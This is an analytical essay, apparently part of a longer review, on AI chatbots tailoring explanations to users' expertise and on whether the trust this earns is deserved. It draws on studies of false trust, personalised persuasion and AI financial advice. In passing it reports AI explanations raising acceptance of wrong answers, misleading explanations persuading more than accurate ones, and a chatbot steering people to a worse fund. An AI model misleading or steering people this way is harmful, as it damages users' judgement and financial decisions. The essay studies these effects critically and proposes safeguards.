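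Users seemed less satisfied when the chatbot sounded less expert than they were, but not when it sounded more expert. This resembles the floor claim, that an explanation does harm only when it falls below the listener's level. The penalty appeared mainly in complex tasks such as analysing or creating something. But users at each level wrote more when the chatbot answered at about their own level, so the evidence for matching depends on whether the goal is satisfaction or engagement.

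These findings are correlational, and an AI model estimated both satisfaction and expertise. The 57.4 percent figure may also be too high, because an expert who types a short question can look like a novice.

A chatbot can correct a bad first guess about a listener's level by checking whether the listener follows. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) tried to get a model to do this through its instructions. Meta's Llama 3.1 explained the board game Quarto, black holes or the stages of sleep to 277 people. The researchers instructed it either just to explain the topic or to also look for gaps in the person's knowledge and adjust the explanation to fit.

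With the longer instructions, the chatbot asked more questions, and people took a more active part and rated it as more responsive to them. But they did no better on a test of the topic afterwards (74.6 percent correct, against 75.1 with the basic instructions). The chatbot also adjusted its explanations erratically. In the 14 conversations where people indicated that they hadn't understood, the next explanations scored about 14 percent easier on a readability formula when the topic was black holes and 15 percent easier when it was sleep, but 38 percent harder when it was Quarto. Fourteen conversations are very few, though, and adding an example, for instance, can make an explanation clearer without shortening its sentences.

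People in both groups felt that they understood much more after the conversation than before, so their feeling of progress did not show which chatbot explained better. A chatbot that asks "Does that make sense?" may therefore learn very little about whether the listener understood.

### Asking, testing, inferring and offering a control

The easiest way to learn someone's level is to ask, as Ross and colleagues did. How well this works depends on the subject. An earlier study by Nückles and Stürz, which Wittwer's first experiment built on, gave advisers the laypeople's ratings of their own computer knowledge. Those laypeople also learned more than a group whose advisers had no ratings, and they wrote back half as often. Wittwer cites research in which people's ratings of their computer skills predicted their test results well. Self-ratings seem less reliable for financial knowledge. People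 in the study described earlier rated themselves fairly highly on average, but many missed the question on spreading risk.

An overconfident client may also be too embarrassed to say that she's lost, so the adviser never finds out that her rating was wrong.

A test avoids that problem, but short tests are noisy. Suppose a person has an even chance on each question of a 12-question test, and an adviser converts her score to a six-step scale by halving it, as Wittwer did. By luck alone, she will land at least one step from her true level about 39 percent of the time, and at least two steps away about 4 percent of the time. Longer tests are more accurate, but few people want to take one before asking about their pension. A general score can also miss the gap in knowledge that matters for the question. Wittwer's first panel included two terms tied to the question for this reason. An adviser can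 do something similar by asking a client what she understands by "diversified".

A third way is to infer the level from how the person writes. Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, point out that words alone can mislead, because experts may simplify a question to save time and novices may borrow technical terms they don't understand. Their system therefore also records how people type. Experts typed the technical terms in their questions faster and more evenly than beginners. In a study with 40 students and 1,270 questions, the system's estimate differed from the person's own rating by an average of 0.40 steps on a five-step scale, compared with 0.49 using words alone and 1.16 for the best earlier method they tried.

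The earlier methods are weak baselines. Half of the questions came from people who rated themselves as novices on that question, so a program that always predicted "novice" would have been off by only about 0.95. Park and colleagues' system does much better, but it had ten earlier questions from the same person, each labelled with her own rating. It would probably do worse with a stranger's first question. A more basic problem is that the system predicts the person's own rating, so a perfect version would reproduce her overconfidence. Typing speed may also reflect someone's age, or whether she is writing in a second language. Some people won't like a financial adviser that records their keystrokes.

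The fourth way is to let listeners set the level themselves. Panigrahi and August gave 16 people, mostly from research and science backgrounds, a chatbot with a slider that ran from 1 (least complex) to 5. Participants explored scientific topics they knew little about, once with the slider and once without. Thirteen liked having the control. Seven had tried describing the level they wanted to the ordinary chatbot, four of them before they had seen the slider. Ten said the levels should differ more from one another.

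A slider lets people adjust the level as their needs change. A professor may want a simple definition of a term in her own field because she is preparing a lecture for first-year students, and a test of her knowledge would not reveal that. But the experiment didn't measure whether people chose a level that helped them learn. Research on the easiness effect found that an easy text can make readers too sure of their own judgement, so someone who sets the slider to 1 and finds everything clear has little reason to move it.

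## AI systems that adapt their explanations, and whether the trust they gain is deserved

If a human adviser gives an analyst a childish answer, she can infer that the adviser probably doesn't know much more, since otherwise he would have said more. Such inferences may be one reason people trust a speaker whose explanations fit them. They work reasonably well with people, but perhaps not with a machine that can write at any level. Someone who sets a chatbot's complexity slider to 1 and gets the same childish answer learns nothing about the chatbot from the style, because she asked for it.

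### From style to competence

Suppose the analyst thinks at first that an adviser is as likely to be competent as not. Competent advisers give an expert a simplistic answer 30 percent of the time, perhaps because they are in a hurry. Incompetent ones do so 90 percent of the time, because they have little else to offer. (The numbers are invented.) If she gets a simplistic answer, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the adviser is competent:

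$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.25$$

A sophisticated answer raises the chance that the adviser is competent to 0.875, because 70 percent of competent advisers give one and only 10 percent of incompetent ones do. So the listener is right to rate an adviser as less competent if he oversimplifies.

If the advisers are AI systems, some know finance and some don't, but all of them can easily write at any level. A system that doesn't know finance then need not sound simplistic more often than one that does. If both sound simplistic 30 percent of the time, the two terms in the denominator are equal and the answer stays at 0.5, whichever style she hears. The table shows the cases in between.

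| How often incompetent speakers sound simplistic | Chance of competence after a simplistic answer | Chance of competence after a sophisticated answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The argument assumes that listeners judge competence by style. Knowledgeable listeners may not need to, since an analyst can check whether a chatbot uses "convexity" correctly. Beginners can't, so they rely on the rule of thumb that anyone who explains something clearly must understand it. That rule is fair for people, but a chatbot can explain a false claim as clearly as a true one, so beginners may be more easily misled than analysts.

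This argument also assumes that style was a good guide to expertise before AI systems made it less reliable. It may not have been, since a salesman can pick up an expert's phrases in a week. But the salesman runs out of phrases after two or three follow-up questions, while a chatbot can keep producing them.

Another doubtful premise is that AI systems can pitch an explanation at any level they choose. They often miss, as the last section showed, and a miss shows the listener how poorly the chatbot has understood her. Suppose that strong systems misjudge the analyst 10 percent of the time and weak ones 30 percent. A badly pitched answer then lowers the chance that she is talking to a strong system from 0.5 to 0.25, while a well-pitched one raises it only to 0.56. On these numbers it would be rational for her to lose much more trust after a mismatch than she gains after a match. But a system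 can be good at reading people without knowing finance, or the reverse.

The calculation also starts from even odds, though the analyst often has other evidence about an AI system. She can look up how a model scores on finance questions, or remember how often it has misled her, and a record like that deserves far more weight than style. This seems to me the best objection to the argument's more pessimistic reading, because it leaves listeners with a good way to judge AI systems, though they may not use it.

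### Trust in right and wrong answers

If an explanation's style is a poor guide to whether an AI system is right, the trust gained by a good explanation is deserved only if the explanation raises trust more in right answers than in wrong ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* measured both effects. It gave 125 high-school graduates eight hard problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry, from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They had enough schooling to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each problem came with an AI system's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

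One group of 25 saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| Argument for it | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 |
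| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

The researchers conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations improve their judgement. Their results are more favourable to one-sided explanations than this conclusion suggests. Showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Showing an argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by only 4.

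These findings are not very certain, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The standard error of a difference between two groups is therefore about 7 points, which is as large as the apparent benefit of hearing both sides. The experiment also did not vary how difficult the explanations were, so it is evidence about explanations in general and only indirectly about matched ones.

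How much people knew seemed to make a difference. Among those who said they couldn't solve a problem, 54 percent of the answers they accepted were wrong, whether they saw an argument for the answer or no explanation at all. Half of all the answers were wrong, so they would have done slightly better by accepting answers at random. When they saw arguments on both sides, the figure fell to 46 percent. Among people who thought they might solve the problem, it was 51 percent with no explanation and 36 percent with arguments on both sides.

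People who said they already knew the answer judged 62 percent of answers correctly with the two-sided explanation, compared with 80 percent with no explanation. This looks like the expertise reversal effect. But few participants claimed to know an answer, and 62 percent could be as few as 8 correct judgements out of 13.

People's ratings of the full reasoning were a poor guide to whether it had helped them. When they rated it as helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent of them correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly.

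In a larger experiment with easier decisions, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70 percent of the time. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were of similar length and reading level.

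People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came without one. Extremely persuasive explanations were no more effective than neutral ones, and if anything less so. People's accuracy didn't change detectably. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because their willingness to follow predictions increased at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones.

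Undiscriminating trust isn't always worthless, though. Suppose that people have two options, that the AI system is right with probability p, and that an explanation makes them x points more likely to follow it whether or not it is right. Their accuracy then changes by

$$px - (1-p)x = (2p-1)x$$

points. In the study of exam problems, p was 0.5, so such trust could gain nothing. At 70 percent, a 5-point rise in following the system improves accuracy by 2 points, which is too little for an experiment of this size to notice. At 95 percent it improves accuracy by 4.5 points. Listeners can therefore gain from trusting a very reliable system more, even if its explanations do nothing to help them catch its mistakes. The formula doesn't apply to a system that someone has built to mislead them, because its errors fall where they do the listener most harm.

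Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, looked at where the extra trust comes from. They showed 128 people seven charts of the kind data scientists use to explain a model's predictions, for instance by showing which facts about a patient raised the predicted risk of death. Each person saw every chart once alone and once with a plain-language explanation by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanations raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01.

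Statistically, the feeling of understanding accounted for nearly all of the gain in trust. The explanations raised that feeling by 0.351 points, and each extra point of it was associated with 0.682 more points of trust, which together account for 0.239 of the total gain of 0.255. People who seldom used such charts gained the most, as one would expect if plain language mainly helps those who lack the background.

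The researchers say that the explanations may have produced either real understanding or an illusion of it. They didn't test comprehension, or whether people could tell good predictions from bad ones. Another doubt arises because they asked the model to include "any relevant accuracy improvements". The text for a chart about faulty circuit boards therefore included the statement that such charts had raised the share of defects inspectors caught from 82 to 93 percent. That gives readers a reason to trust the system even if they have no idea what the chart means. This chart also produced one of the largest gains.

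### What personalisation adds

An AI system could gain more trust than it deserves by tailoring its messages to each listener. In several large experiments so far, tailoring has made messages slightly more persuasive.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about political issues. A conversation without personalisation moved people's opinions by about 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers tried personalising conversations by giving the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, and by training models on data that included age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points, a 5 percent increase, and no version of it added more than 1 point.

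Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence helped much more, adding 2.29 points compared with an instruction simply to be persuasive. This fits the suspicion that the MIT chatbot that talked down to people failed mainly because it gave them less information. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a listener who trusts an explanation because it is full of facts may be trusting the version with more errors.

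Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, on immigration and what schools should teach. GPT-4 wrote either a general message or one tailored to the reader, using details such as age, religion, income, occupation, education and political party. Both moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear difference between them. The experiments could have detected a gap of about 1.5 points, so they don't rule out a gain as small as the British one.

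Personalisation did slightly better in China. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 people discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot built on DeepSeek-V3. Average attitudes towards the food rose from 3.77 to 4.62 out of 7. When the chatbot was given both the person's demographic details and how risky they thought the food was, attitudes rose 0.19 points more than with a general version. Neither kind of information alone produced a detectable gain over the general version.

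The p-value for the combination was 0.031, which would not be significant after correcting for tests of three kinds of personalisation. The gain was also clearest among people who already saw little risk, not those who most needed persuading. Everyone in the study talked to a persuasive chatbot, so part of the overall rise may come from answering the same questions twice.

None of these experiments matched messages to what people knew about the subject, so their results are only indirect evidence about the matching claim. The American and Chinese experiments included education, but not knowledge of immigration policy or gene editing. Knowledge probably matters more than age or party, because it determines whether a listener can follow the message. For example, an explanation of convexity won't help someone who doesn't know what a bond is, even if it suits her age and politics.

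The "general" conversations may also have included some matching. A person who asks a chatbot what a tariff is reveals something about how much she knows, and the chatbot can adjust its next reply without being told to. In the British study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a fixed message by the same model. Some of that advantage might come from answering people at their own level. But the American experiments found no advantage for conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't measure how the difficulty of the replies changed.

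### Changing the words or changing the advice

Suppose a beginner and an analyst with the same income and savings ask a chatbot what to do with their money. It might give them the same recommendation in different words, or it might recommend shares to the analyst and a savings account to the beginner. The matching claim is only about the wording, but a system that adapts to its users can easily change the recommendation too.

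In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues measured how much the advice changes. They had about 1,000 American adults write messages to a chatbot describing their finances and asking how much to spend and how to invest. Then they simulated 1,000 working lives. At each age from 22 to 89, the simulation picked a message by someone in similar circumstances, replaced its figures with the simulated person's, and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A second model turned the advice into amounts to save and invest. The simulation applied those amounts, added a year of pay rises, job losses and market returns, and repeated the process for the next age.

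To compare two groups of users, the researchers ran the simulation once with each group's messages and kept chance events the same in both runs. Any difference in wealth must therefore come from how the two groups wrote and how the model replied.

| Whose messages | Wealth at 60 | Amount saved | Share in risky assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People new to AI financial advice, against those who had used it | −5.7% | −4.3% | no clear difference |
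| Low financial literacy, against high | −4.1% | no clear difference | −2.4 points |
| Women, against men | −4.1% | no clear difference | −3.5 points |

The gap for newcomers is almost 100,000 dollars. They got advice to save less, while people with low financial literacy got advice to hold fewer shares.

Less wealth at 60 doesn't necessarily mean the advice was worse. Someone who dislikes risk may be right to hold fewer shares, and someone who saves less has more to spend along the way. Choukhmane and colleagues also found that the model generally recommended more saving than their economic theory could easily justify. To explain its advice, they had to assume a person who values spending next year slightly more than spending now. So the newcomers' lower savings may be closer to what the theory recommends. It is harder to defend giving people different advice because of how they write when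 their finances are the same.

People may get different advice because they ask different questions or because the model treats them differently. Choukhmane and colleagues separated these two causes for gender by adding a label such as "I am a man" to messages that didn't mention it. About two thirds of the gender difference in recommended shares came from what men and women wrote, and one third from the label alone. Researchers could test the effect of knowledge the same way, by adding "I know very little about investing" to an otherwise identical message and checking whether only the vocabulary of the reply changes.

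It might be hard to simplify the wording of advice without changing the advice. The MIT chatbot that spoke at the lowest level wasn't allowed to use the word "stocks", which would make it difficult to recommend an index fund. In the simulations, the advice for people with low financial literacy used words such as "equity" and "portfolio" less often and put less of their money in shares. The simpler wording may have led to the simpler portfolio, or the users' cautious messages may have prompted both.

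The advice differed between groups, but it was fairly good for all of them, and everyone would probably be better off with it than without it. A third of those surveyed held no shares, whereas if the simulated people followed the chatbot's advice, over 99 percent of them would invest in the stock market, mostly through diversified funds.

### The case for adapting, and the case against

The best argument for adaptive explanation is that it gives more people access to advice. *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, an article by Vereckey for MIT's business school, quotes Choukhmane as saying that many people who would benefit from financial advice can't afford it. A free chatbot doesn't help them if it explains diversification in terms that only an analyst can follow. Comprehension is also a strong reason to adapt explanations, at least when people have to use what they learn, as the laypeople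 who answered computing questions for themselves did. A chatbot that corrects false beliefs also does more good if people can follow its corrections.

However, an adviser who wants to sell a bad fund can use the same techniques. The same could be said of good grammar, but adaptation by AI differs because each listener gets her own version in private. A regulator or a journalist can read a misleading brochure and see what every customer saw, but nobody else sees a million separate conversations.

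Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones did. The chatbot in the fund experiment also easily steered people to the worse fund.

Plain words can expose a flaw in an argument, as with the salesman's claim about his fund's three good years, but a simplified version can also leave the flaw out. Easy texts make readers more confident in their own judgement, so they won't always notice the omission.

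Another objection is that adapted explanations can be condescending, even when everything the chatbot says is true. A system that treats someone as a beginner has made a judgement about her that she can't see and may want to dispute. It might misjudge her because she is typing on a train and her messages are short and misspelled. A human adviser who made that mistake would soon notice it from her expression, which a text chatbot can't see.

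Unequal content is the most serious objection because the listener can't detect it. A beginner who is recommended a savings account and an analyst who is recommended an index fund may both leave satisfied, since each found the explanation clear and neither saw the other's. Trust questionnaires wouldn't reveal the problem and would probably make it look like a success.

Adapting the wording of an explanation is easy to defend. Adapting the advice is defensible when it rests on facts the person has given, such as her income or how soon she needs the money, but her writing style should not determine how much she is told to save. A system that adapts its wording may also adapt its advice to her writing style without anyone intending it.

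### Safeguards

Giving arguments for and against an answer is the safeguard that most directly addresses false trust. To reliably detect a drop in false trust as small as the one in the study of exam problems, an experiment would need about 800 judgements of wrong answers in each group, or 200 people judging four each, compared with 25 in that study. The listener also has to follow and weigh two arguments, which may put the explanation back above a beginner's level.

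Citing sources may help too. *Evaluating the False Trust* describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. The evidence on disclaimers is less clear. Marusich and colleagues say that Bo, Wan and Anderson found that a permanent disclaimer tended to improve people's reliance on AI answers, but *Evaluating the False Trust* reports that the interventions in the same experiment reduced excessive reliance without helping people rely on AI appropriately.

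Warnings about a speaker's bias or interests don't reliably help people tell good advice from bad. A warning of political bias made a chatbot less persuasive even when it was correcting misconceptions, and disclosing a bank's conflict of interest didn't protect people from bad advice.

The most promising safeguard against unequal content is to collect the same facts from everyone before giving advice. Choukhmane and colleagues compared ordinary messages with a standard one that set out a person's age, income, savings and job, and assumptions about taxes and returns. With ordinary messages, the advice led people to cut their spending by about half when they lost a job, even if they had savings. With the standard message, the cut was smaller and spending recovered sooner. A chatbot could ask for these facts in whatever words suit the user, base its recommendation on them alone, and only then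 decide how complex to make the explanation. This should keep the user's writing style from affecting the advice, though none of these studies tested it.

Vereckey reports another suggestion from Choukhmane, that a model should ideally state its inferences about users. It might write, "I've assumed that you're new to investing and would rather avoid large losses. Is that right?" That would answer part of the objection about condescension, because the user could correct a wrong guess. But it could also offend someone who would never have noticed the guess, and an overconfident user might persuade the chatbot to give explanations she can't follow.

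None of these experiments tested a safeguard at different levels of explanation difficulty. To find out whether matching earns a system trust it doesn't deserve, researchers could take a system that is wrong at a known rate and explain its answers to each person at, above or below their level. Matching would be helping people to judge if it raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones, but only making the system more persuasive if it raised both equally.
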